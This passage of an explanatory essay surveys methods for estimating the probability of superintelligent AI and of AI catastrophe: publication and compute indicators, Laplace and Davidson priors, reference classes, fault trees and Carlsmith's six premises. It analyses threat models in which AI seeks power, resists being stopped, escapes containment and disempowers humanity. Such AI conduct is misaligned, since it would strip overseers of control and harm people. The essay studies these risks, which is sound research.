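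Patent applicants also change their vocabulary. Large language models are the best-known "autoregressive" models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Yet WIPO's category for autoregressive models grew only from 126 patent families in 2023 to 557 in 2025, while its category for language models grew sixteenfold. WIPO thinks applicants switched to the more popular term. Patents on speech and music fell in 2024 even as companies released new voice products, perhaps because those products now run on language models and analysts count their patents as text.

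AI can now write the papers, which is a newer problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. Many had proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

These model-written papers equal about 0.3% of a year's AI papers, and most would not be counted as AI papers because their subject is mathematics. A database that records only titles, dates and topics would not show that a model wrote them, which is the important fact.

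Automated writing also makes the number of papers a less reliable sign of how many researchers work in a field. A doubling used to be decent evidence that more researchers had joined, because every paper took somebody months of work, but now one company could cause it by running a model for a few weeks.

### Chips and money

Computing power is harder to hide than a method. Large data centres need land, electricity and chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading AI chips. According to Stanford HAI, the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or doubled about every seven months. It has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

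Outsiders can estimate how much computing went into a model even if its developer says nothing about the method:

computing = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × training time

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company gets 40% of that in practice. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company got only 30%, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵. That difference hardly matters when the amount of computation used in training has grown by factors of thousands.

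When Epoch AI lacks the information to calculate how much computing a model used, it sometimes estimates the amount from the model's test scores, by comparing them with the scores of models whose computing is known. This is reasonable, but the resulting estimates are not independent evidence that more computing leads to better scores.

Nobody knows how much computing power a superintelligence would need. Bostrom estimated that matching a human brain would take 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 100 H100 chips can do that, and the world now has the equivalent of about 17 million. Anyone who expected superintelligence as soon as hardware reached that speed would already have been wrong. Either his estimate was far too low or, more likely, hardware was only part of the problem.

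Better methods also reduce the computing needed for a given ability. According to Stanford HAI, the openly available model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, largely because its training data was carefully selected. Progress could therefore continue after growth in the number of chips slows. It could also stall while companies are still buying chips, for example if they run short of good training text, which Epoch AI projects could happen between 2026 and 2032.

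Spending is an even less reliable guide to AI ability. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Yet the best Chinese model was only 2.7% behind the best American one on a leaderboard where people vote for the answer they prefer. Chinese state funds, which these figures leave out, may explain some of the mismatch. Voters may also be unable to tell very strong models apart.

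### From activity to probability

These indicators help a government decide which companies to inspect. Papers and patents show that language models have displaced older methods, and the list of notable models shows that a few companies build most of the strongest systems. Chip purchases are probably the best public sign of who could train a much larger model next year, and a sudden halt in them would also be informative.

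Estimating the probability of superintelligence also requires judging how much more likely these trends would be if it were coming than if it were not. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will build superintelligence by 2040. She thinks a boom like the present one would be 90% likely if that were true. But investors would also fund AI that was merely useful, so she puts the chance of such a boom at 60% even if superintelligence does not arrive by 2040. The boom therefore multiplies her odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises her probability from 10% to about 14%.

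Ben thinks any technology this profitable would have produced the same boom, so he doesn't change his mind at all. Ana had to use her own judgement to choose her 90% and 60%, which aren't in any database of papers, patents or chips, so more precise counts would not settle her disagreement with Ben.

All of this concerns only whether someone will build a superintelligence. The probability of disaster also depends on what happens afterwards, and the obvious thing to count for that is safety research. According to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.*, a newsletter article on the Stanford figures, China produced 812 papers on responsible AI in 2025 and the United States produced 394. Responsible AI includes fairness and privacy, so only some of these papers would have any bearing on loss of control.

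Even a count of only the papers on loss of control would be ambiguous. More papers might mean that researchers were solving the problem, or that they had more misbehaviour by AI systems to study. A count of papers on air safety would be ambiguous in the same way, but researchers can estimate the danger of flying from records of flights and crashes instead.

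## Can its probability be estimated from past events?

The probability of a disaster caused by superintelligent AI can't be estimated by counting past cases, because there has never been a superintelligence, harmful or harmless. Estimates for floods and asteroids do start from counts. If a river has risen above a certain level four times in 200 years, the chance in any one year is about 2%. For a flood higher than any on record, engineers who plan flood defences fit a curve to each year's highest level and extend it.

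Researchers can disagree about a disaster's probability even when they have a good record of past events. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* (Noy and Uher, 2022) surveys research on solar storms, which can damage power grids. The storms of 1859 and 1921 were about three times as powerful as the one in 1989 that left more than six million people in Quebec without power for about nine hours. Researchers usually expect a storm as big as those two once in 100 years, or about a 10% chance per decade, but one team puts the chance at only 0.46% to 1.88% per decade. Noy and Uher accept that research on catastrophes that have never happened is "more speculative".

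### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Surgeons also have to judge the risk of disasters they haven't seen. If a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a death, the death rate so far is 0%, but the next patient could still die. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If something has happened in none of *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. For this surgeon, the limit is about 3%.

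The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each operation has a probability *p* of killing the patient, the chance of *n* operations without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. If the risk were any higher, the chance of seeing no deaths would be less than 5%. The result is an upper limit, not a best guess, so the true risk could be far lower.

For the chance that a superintelligence causes a catastrophe, *n* is zero. Any number raised to the power of zero is 1, so the data put no upper limit on *p*.

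The rule doesn't apply to a count of AI models, even though counting them would make *n* bigger. If developers had released 1,000 models and none had wiped out humanity, the rule would put the risk below 0.3% per model. But O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, notes that the rule requires independent events with a constant probability. AI models aren't independent, since developers build them with similar methods and often from one another. The probability isn't constant either, because a superintelligence would differ from earlier models in the ability that makes people afraid of it.

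### Laplace's rule

Past events are more useful for estimating when AI will reach a given level, because researchers have been trying for decades. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, applies the rule to AGI, which it defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The report counts each year of AI research as a trial that could have produced AGI, and so far every trial has failed.

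Laplace's rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance of *n* + *m* failures in a row is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second fraction by the first gives the chance that *n* failures will lead to *m* more. Subtracting the answer from 1 gives the chance of success:

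P(success within *m* years) = m / (n + m + 1)

AI research became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without producing AGI. The rule then gives a 30/101, or about 30%, chance of AGI within the next 30 years. But it is also reasonable to start counting in 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. With only 14 years of failure, the chance rises to 30/45, or about 67%. The result depends on the start date, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose one.

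The rule also doesn't account for how hard a goal is. Applying it to superintelligence instead of AGI would give the same 30%, because neither has arrived since 1956.

Davidson's main objection is that Laplace's rule starts with too high an estimate. The rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so in 1956 it would have given researchers an even chance of building AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting each month as a trial, instead of each year, would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and an estimate that starts much too high will still be too high after decades of failure. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will probably stand for about another month. Anyone who knows that most buildings last much longer should start from a different assumption.

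### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the idea of repeated trials but let the user choose four inputs. The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first attempt. The start date and the definition of a trial determine how many attempts have failed. The number of "virtual successes" controls how quickly those failures lower the estimate. Laplace's rule works as though researchers had already seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before they began. Davidson usually keeps the one success but adds many more imaginary failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N*, the formula becomes:

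P(success within *m* years) = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson prefers a value of about 300, under which the researchers of 1956 would have had a 25% chance of success within a century. The table compares the two values for the 30 years after 2026. Davidson considers every start date in the table except 2012.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Laplace's rule | First-trial probability of 1/300 |
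|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep learning takes off | 67% | 8.7% |
| 2000 | Computing power similar to a brain's becomes affordable | 53% | 8.5% |
| 1956 | AI research becomes a field | 30% | 7.5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 27% | 7.3% |
| 1650 | Philosophers try to express reasoning in symbols | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to save labour | 0.4% | 0.4% |

With Davidson's starting point, beginning the count in 1945 rather than 2012 makes little difference. Beginning it in 5000 BC still gives a very low figure, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted earlier years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 modern years.

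Seventy years of failure to build AGI are weak evidence that it won't arrive soon. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, they lower the chance of success in the next year only to 1/370. A person who thinks AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon therefore needs a better reason than this record of failure.

The first-trial probability now matters most. With a 1956 start, a value of 1/100 gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2056, and 1/1000 gives 2.7%. To choose a value, Davidson used reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to be used to estimate a frequency. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers set themselves and eventually reached, in a median time of 75 years, but treated the list cautiously because it leaves out failures. Technologies that transformed work and society as much as AGI might are very rare, which suggested a value below 1/130. Famous mathematical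 conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. Davidson thought the data on conjectures were his best but also the least relevant, and he called all these arguments "fairly weak".

He also tried other definitions of a trial. Counting calendar years gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers had done gave 8%, and counting each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest model gave 15%. The last two figures are higher because research and computing have grown so fast that many more trials fit into the years up to 2036. He then combined all three definitions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% chance, with a range of 1% to 18%.

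A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the method on the forum LessWrong, called the prior "useless" because nobody can say what a "first trial" at AGI would be. That is a fair objection to modelling AGI development as repeated trials. It matters less for the numbers, because a first-trial probability of 1/300 can also be stated as a 25% chance within a century, which makes sense without any trials. But choosing 25% over 5% or 60% still requires a justification.

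### What the years since 2021 imply

Davidson calculated in advance that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. No recognized system met his definition by then, so his method now gives the lower figure.

Over the same period, AI systems went from writing passable paragraphs to solving research-level mathematics. Davidson's method doesn't include this progress, because the only result it uses is whether AGI exists. He deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI, so that people could judge it separately and then combine it with his estimate. Suppose someone starts at 4.6% and thinks the progress since 2021 is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as if it won't. Their estimate rises to about 33%. If they think it is only twice as likely, the estimate rises to about 9%. The result therefore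 depends heavily on how the person interprets recent progress.

Some of the inputs are also out of date. Davidson's conservative assumption was that the most expensive training run by 2036 would use $100 million of computing, and his aggressive one was $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. In the version that counts computing, faster growth lowers the estimate because every increase so far has been another failed trial. But if spending keeps growing, there will also be more trials before 2036, which raises the estimate.

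### Reference classes for the harm

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the probability of the harm itself from past frequencies. He looked for sets of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to, and asked how often the events in each set had led to extinction or something like it. He described the work as rough and encouraged readers to change his choices. The table gives his estimates of the chance of human extinction within 50 years of the invention of superhuman AGI.

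| Reference class | What he counted | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | Other species they wiped out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Inventions that looked threatening | Human extinctions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Existing AI systems | Deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Other known extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |

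In the arithmetic column, the highest figure is more than 1,000 times the lowest. An arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, in which large numbers dominate. A geometric mean gives small numbers much more influence. (The geometric mean for AI systems is the higher of the two because Freitas-Groff first replaced estimates of zero with the next lowest.)

An estimate based on species depends heavily on which species are put in the class. About half of all species of very large animals (megafauna) died out after humans arrived, so if humans are the only relevant case, the frequency is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, including humans, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. Averaged over all eight, the frequency is about 6%, and over some 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%. The fossil evidence is the same in each case, and it can't show whether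 a superintelligence would be more like a human or another great ape.

No invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Freitas-Groff used a standard prior that gives a probability of 1/(2 + 2*n*) after *n* inventions without an extinction. Grouping threatening inventions into nine broad categories gives 5%, while counting about 80 of them individually gives 0.6%. The record is also consistent with much higher risks. Even if each of the nine categories had carried a 40% risk of extinction, humanity would have had a 1% chance of surviving them all.

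Existing AI systems have killed very few people. Freitas-Groff's data had at most a few dozen fatal incidents, and more plausibly fewer than ten. He fitted several curves to the deaths and extended them to 8 billion deaths. A normal (bell-shaped) curve falls so quickly that it makes such an event practically impossible. A Pareto curve has a "fat tail", so extreme events stay possible even when most events are small, and it gave a probability of up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. The economist Martin Weitzman, whom Noy and Uher cite, pointed out that it is hard to tell how fat a tail is when the extreme events are far outside anyone's experience.

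Product defects are easier to count. American regulators and manufacturers have recalled about 58% of car models within 50 years of production, while drug companies have withdrawn 1.35% of new drugs for safety reasons. These figures are harder to interpret, though, because it isn't clear which kind of defect, if either, resembles a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal.

### Does averaging solve the reference class problem?

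Every event belongs to many classes, and the classes can have very different frequencies. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 40-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons can be grouped with 40-year-old men, smokers or marathon runners, and each group has its own death rate. An insurer can at least check old records to see which grouping predicts deaths best.

Astronomers have the same problem with superflares, which are flares far bigger than any directly observed on the Sun. Noy and Uher report that sun-like stars produce flares about 100 times as strong as the 1859 storm roughly every 800 years. Some researchers argue that the Sun's rate could be ten times lower because it is less active than many of those stars. Astronomers can measure stars' activity and compare the Sun only with the less active ones, but people estimating the probability of a superintelligence disaster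 have nothing similar to measure and no past predictions to check.

Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps answering the other's example with one of its own. Freitas-Groff rightly replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who puts the risk at 10% is probably relying on the fate of other species, while someone who puts it at one in a million is probably relying on natural disasters. They can then argue about which comparison is better.

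Averaging the classes does not settle that argument. Freitas-Groff's overall arithmetic mean for extinction within 50 years is 3.75%, more than 100 times his geometric mean of 0.032%. He chose the weights partly by intuition, giving the most weight to species. Adding several more kinds of natural disaster to the list would lower the average, and adding more invasive predators could raise it, though neither change would add any information about AI. He tries to limit this problem by giving less weight to classes that overlap, but deciding how much they overlap also takes judgement.

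His estimates of the probability of extinction range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He concludes that reference classes give a "non-speculative case for concern". They do show that a person can reach a worrying number without imagining a particular story about AI. But although the counts of extinct animals and recalled cars are solid, applying them to superintelligence is still speculative.

### How good are the analogies?

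The comparison with humans' effect on other species has the most influence on people who worry about superintelligence. They argue largely from the claim that any capable agent will tend to gather resources and avoid being stopped, whatever its goals are. If that is true, it should apply to clever animals as well as machines. Humans are the best available test, and they wiped out many species, often without meaning to.

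However, people would design an AI system, choose its goals and test it before release, even if they did so badly. Mammoths had no such influence over humans. Intelligence also doesn't always bring control. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, observes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. And some animals have become far more numerous under human rule. There are billions of chickens, though they have no say in what happens to them, so their case looks more like a permanent loss of control than like extinction.

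An AI system that arrived suddenly, with abilities its surroundings had never had to cope with, would resemble an invasive species. On islands, each newly introduced predatory mammal raised a bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eating mammals had no measurable effect. The harm therefore depended on what the newcomer ate as well as on its being new. An AI system wouldn't prey on people, but it might compete with them for land and energy.

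Companies and governments offer a more reassuring comparison. In some ways they are already more capable than any individual, and people have lived with them for centuries. They also control a large share of resources, with government spending in the United States equal to about 44% of the country's economic output. Freitas-Groff uses figures like this to estimate how much of humanity's resources an AGI might control, and gets between 5% and 60% across all his classes. But a government consists of people and can't function without them, which limits how far it can go against everyone's interests. A superintelligence might not need people. These estimates also don't give the probability of a disaster, since an AI system could run a fifth of the economy under human supervision without causing one.

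Natural disasters seem to be the weakest comparison. Killing every human by accident is very difficult because some people live in remote places and others have stores of food, and an asteroid can't seek them out. Freitas-Groff therefore expects the frequencies of known threats to underestimate the risk from superhuman AGI, which could pursue a goal and deal with obstacles as they came up. However, nobody has established that AI could cause a mass extinction, as scientists have for a large enough asteroid.

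### Records that nobody could have

People could never have a record of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Researchers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions that allow someone to observe the evidence also determine what evidence they can find.

Suppose there are 1,000 inhabited planets, and on each one the inhabitants have a 10% chance of dying out every century. After 40 centuries, about 15 of the planets will still have anyone on them. Historians on those planets who apply the rule of three to their 40 safe centuries will all conclude that the risk is below 7.5% per century, when it is actually 10%. Philosophers disagree about how far survivors should correct for this, partly because survival is more likely where the risk is low, so it may still be some evidence of safety.

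The effect can distort the count of threatening inventions, because anybody who makes such a list will find that none of them caused human extinction, however dangerous they were. If each of the nine categories had carried a 5% risk, humanity would have had a 63% chance of surviving them all, so the distortion would be modest. If each had carried a 40% risk, humanity would almost certainly have gone extinct before anyone could make the list. Freitas-Groff thinks nuclear weapons and synthetic biology are too recent for the effect to be strong.

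One solution is to use evidence that would exist whether or not humans had survived, such as craters on the Moon and fossils of other species. Astronomers can also observe superflares on other stars, and one estimate in Noy and Uher's survey is that a flare big enough to threaten human survival might occur about once in 20 million years. The equivalent evidence for superintelligence would be other civilizations that had built one, but nobody has found any civilization besides our own.

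Smaller AI disasters would leave witnesses, so a record of them would be much less distorted. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is already part of that record. But using such events to estimate the probability of human extinction means extending a curve far beyond the data, and in that range Freitas-Groff's estimates varied from zero to 1 in 10,000 a year.

### Arrival and harm

Past events provide a rough starting point for estimating the probability that superintelligent AI will arrive. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, Davidson's favoured first-trial probabilities of 1/1000 to 1/100 give about a 3% to 15% chance of AGI by 2056. The figure for superintelligence should be somewhat lower, since a system could match people at everything without greatly exceeding them. These estimates leave out everything researchers have learned from testing AI systems, and that evidence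 could reasonably change them substantially.

Almost no past events are comparable to the harm a superintelligent AI might cause. The fate of other species is a reason not to assume that the risk is negligible, but it doesn't provide a probability that would persuade someone who rejects the analogy. Measuring a frequency would require observing actual superintelligences. By the rule of three, people would have to build about 300 of them, all independent of one another, without a catastrophe to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk from each is at most 1%. If the true risk were 1% each, there would be a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe among the 300.

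## Can its probability be calculated step by step?

Engineers can estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident by breaking it down into smaller failures that have happened before. A new reactor has no history of meltdowns, but its pumps, valves and generators resemble parts that have failed many times elsewhere. Several researchers have tried the same approach with AI, listing the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, estimating a probability for each and combining them. But nobody has records of how often these steps happen, so the probabilities are mostly judgement.

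### How engineers do it

A fault tree is a diagram with the accident at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough.

Suppose a reactor overheats in an emergency only if its main pump and its backup pump both fail, and each has a 1% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the AND gate multiplies the two chances, which gives 1 in 10,000. If the failure of either pump were enough, the OR gate would give 1 − 0.99², or about 2%.

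The assumption that failures are independent is often the weak point. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flood disables both pumps, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 900, eleven times higher than before. Something like this happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and three reactors melted down.

Probabilistic risk assessment combines trees like these with estimates of how much damage each accident would do. In 1975 an American study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 years, and five of their cores have melted, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This comparison is rough because the study covered only two American reactors, but it suggests that the estimate was somewhat too low for reactors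 in general.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one kind of AI disaster. In it, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, the improvements lead to a superintelligence capable of taking over the world, and the superintelligence uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Near the top of the tree are six conditions, joined by AND gates:

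- Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The fifth condition is there because some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent machine would see the advantages of cooperating. Others argue that even a goal like playing chess well could lead a machine to hoard the world's resources.

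Barrett and Baum treated each condition in their model as true or false and gave no probabilities, because they thought many of the quantities were too uncertain to estimate without much more research. Still, a disaster that needs all six conditions can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If containment has at most a 10% chance of failing, for example, this disaster has at most a 10% chance of happening.

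The tree also shows where safety measures would help. Boards that review risky research could stop somebody from building a seed AI, while restrictions built into the machine would make containment less likely to fail. But the tree covers only disasters that begin with self-improvement. Calculating the risk from a government that used AI to wage war, or from a society that gradually handed over its decisions to AI, would require a different tree.

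*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to put numbers on AI risks in general. Assessors place each likelihood in a broad band, such as 0.1% to 1%, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. Bands reflect uncertainty better than exact figures, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If three steps each have a band whose top is ten times its bottom, the product can vary by a factor of 1,000.

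Wisakanto and colleagues also explain why the reactor method can't be applied directly to AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each one fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like that. Unlike a breaker, an AI system may also find a way of meeting its objective that its designers never considered.

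### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. A system can meet these conditions without being superintelligent, so the calculation includes some disasters that would not involve superintelligence.

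Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
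| Some of them seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for the first premise comes from Carlsmith's own view of AI progress, informed by expert opinion and by studies at his employer, Open Philanthropy. He expects strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan, because planning is useful for many tasks, but leaves a 20% chance that collections of specialized tools will do the work instead.

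He finds the third premise harder to judge. Developers choose systems that behave well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' goals. But training a system not to seek power might work well enough, and testing should catch many failures. On the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to have given people some warning, though he doubts that every company and country will be careful. The fifth premise is uncertain because $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the disempowerment of humanity.

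The last premise depends on ethics as well as prediction. Someone who thinks the AI systems would create a good future might not consider human disempowerment a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assumed for their model that losing control was not in itself a catastrophe, so a probability from their tree would measure something slightly different.

### How firm is the 5%?

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but faster AI progress could not have been the whole reason, because the product of the figures in the table would rise only to 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. If the premise about incentives were certain too, it would be 9.9%. Anyone who thinks the AI systems of 2026 have confirmed both premises, and who accepts his other original figures, would therefore put the risk at about 10%.

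Small changes to every premise have a large combined effect. Lowering each one by ten percentage points, which takes the last to 85%, gives:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 1.6%

Raising each of the six probabilities by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 13%. Few people could say whether 40% or 50% better describes their view of how hard it will be to make AI safe, yet six such choices change the answer by a factor of eight. Carlsmith tried low and high inputs himself and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind.

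### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the report and published twelve of them with the reviewers' own probabilities. The overall estimates range from 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million, to more than 77%. Half are at or below 2%. The table shows six of the reviewers.

| | Possible by 2070 | Incentives | Hard to make safe | $1 trillion of damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
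|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

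Thorstad, a philosopher, wanted a better argument that AI systems would seek power at all, and doubted that humanity could lose its power permanently. Kokotajlo thought that useful warnings might never come and that people would respond badly if they did. The reviewers' estimates show that intelligent people can read the same long argument and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of millions. The spread isn't a margin of error, because the reviewers were not a random sample.

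The philosopher Wallace and the software engineer both arrive at 2%, for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace thinks such systems are unlikely to be possible by 2070 but would probably do enormous damage if the earlier premises held. The engineer thinks they are very likely to be possible by then but expects people to notice problems in time. If both learned that the systems were now possible and kept their other estimates the same, Wallace's 2% would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to about 2.5%.

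The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same premises to its "superforecasters", people with very good records in forecasting contests. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports that they gave higher probabilities than he had for the first three premises and much lower ones for the rest, including 5% for disempowerment. Their overall estimate was 1%. He moved his own estimates only slightly towards theirs, because he did not find their written arguments persuasive.

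### Does splitting a claim into stages make it look unlikely?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump had to get through and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

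The Arbital article *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this case to criticize the whole method. It argues that almost anything looks improbable when divided into enough stages, because people prefer to give each stage a moderate probability. Ten stages at 80% each, for example, multiply to about 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped set up Arbital, a reference site, calls the method "doomed" and advises against using it.

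Arbital accepts that Trump's victory doesn't prove 2% was a bad estimate in August. The more serious mistake was in the estimates for the later stages. A candidate who has won four difficult stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance at the fifth should be higher.

The same mistake could make an AI disaster look much too unlikely. Suppose Ana thinks AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. Each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. But the steps tend to happen together. If AI is hard to control, the chance of all six is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and if it is easy, the chance is close to zero. Ana's probability of disaster should be the average of the two, about 27%.

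Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks Carlsmith's figure is far too low. Carlsmith's report includes a shorter version of the argument with three premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) put these at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected that even this was too low, partly because he had not fully corrected for the multiple-stage problem. Similarly, Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%.

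Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. His own figures for the shorter version were 65%, 35% and 20%, which also come to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of stages did not matter, since he already knew his first answer and tried to make the versions agree. His better reply is that some events do need many things to happen, and a single overall guess can hide this. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman (2016) similarly defends his estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them, will work. He agrees that careless use of stages misleads people, but says he used conditional probabilities and still thinks the method is generally good.

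The superforecasters' median answers for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. Some of them may have given probabilities for the premises that were too low, but the gap doesn't prove a mistake, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

### Other routes to disaster

A chain of premises also leaves out any disaster that happens another way. Somebody might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats his 5% as a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for other disasters caused by power-seeking AI. He excludes disasters in which people misuse AI they still control.

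*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's chain with Soares's view that any one of several conditions could be enough for a catastrophe. On Soares's view, many things must go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving. Moderate probabilities, which made disaster look unlikely in Carlsmith's chain, make it look likely here.

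Listing routes to disaster has its own bias, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose someone lists 20 independent routes and gives each a 2% chance because that seems too small to argue about. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is then 33%. If the right figure for each were 0.2%, the total would be about 4%. People are poor at telling 2% from 0.2%, and the errors add up over a long list.

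An analyst who draws a full fault tree can avoid choosing between these views, because the tree uses AND gates for the steps in each route and OR gates to combine the routes. But the analyst still has to decide whether safety needs a special effort or disaster needs an unusual run of bad luck, which is much of what Soares and Carlsmith disagree about.

### Distributions instead of single numbers

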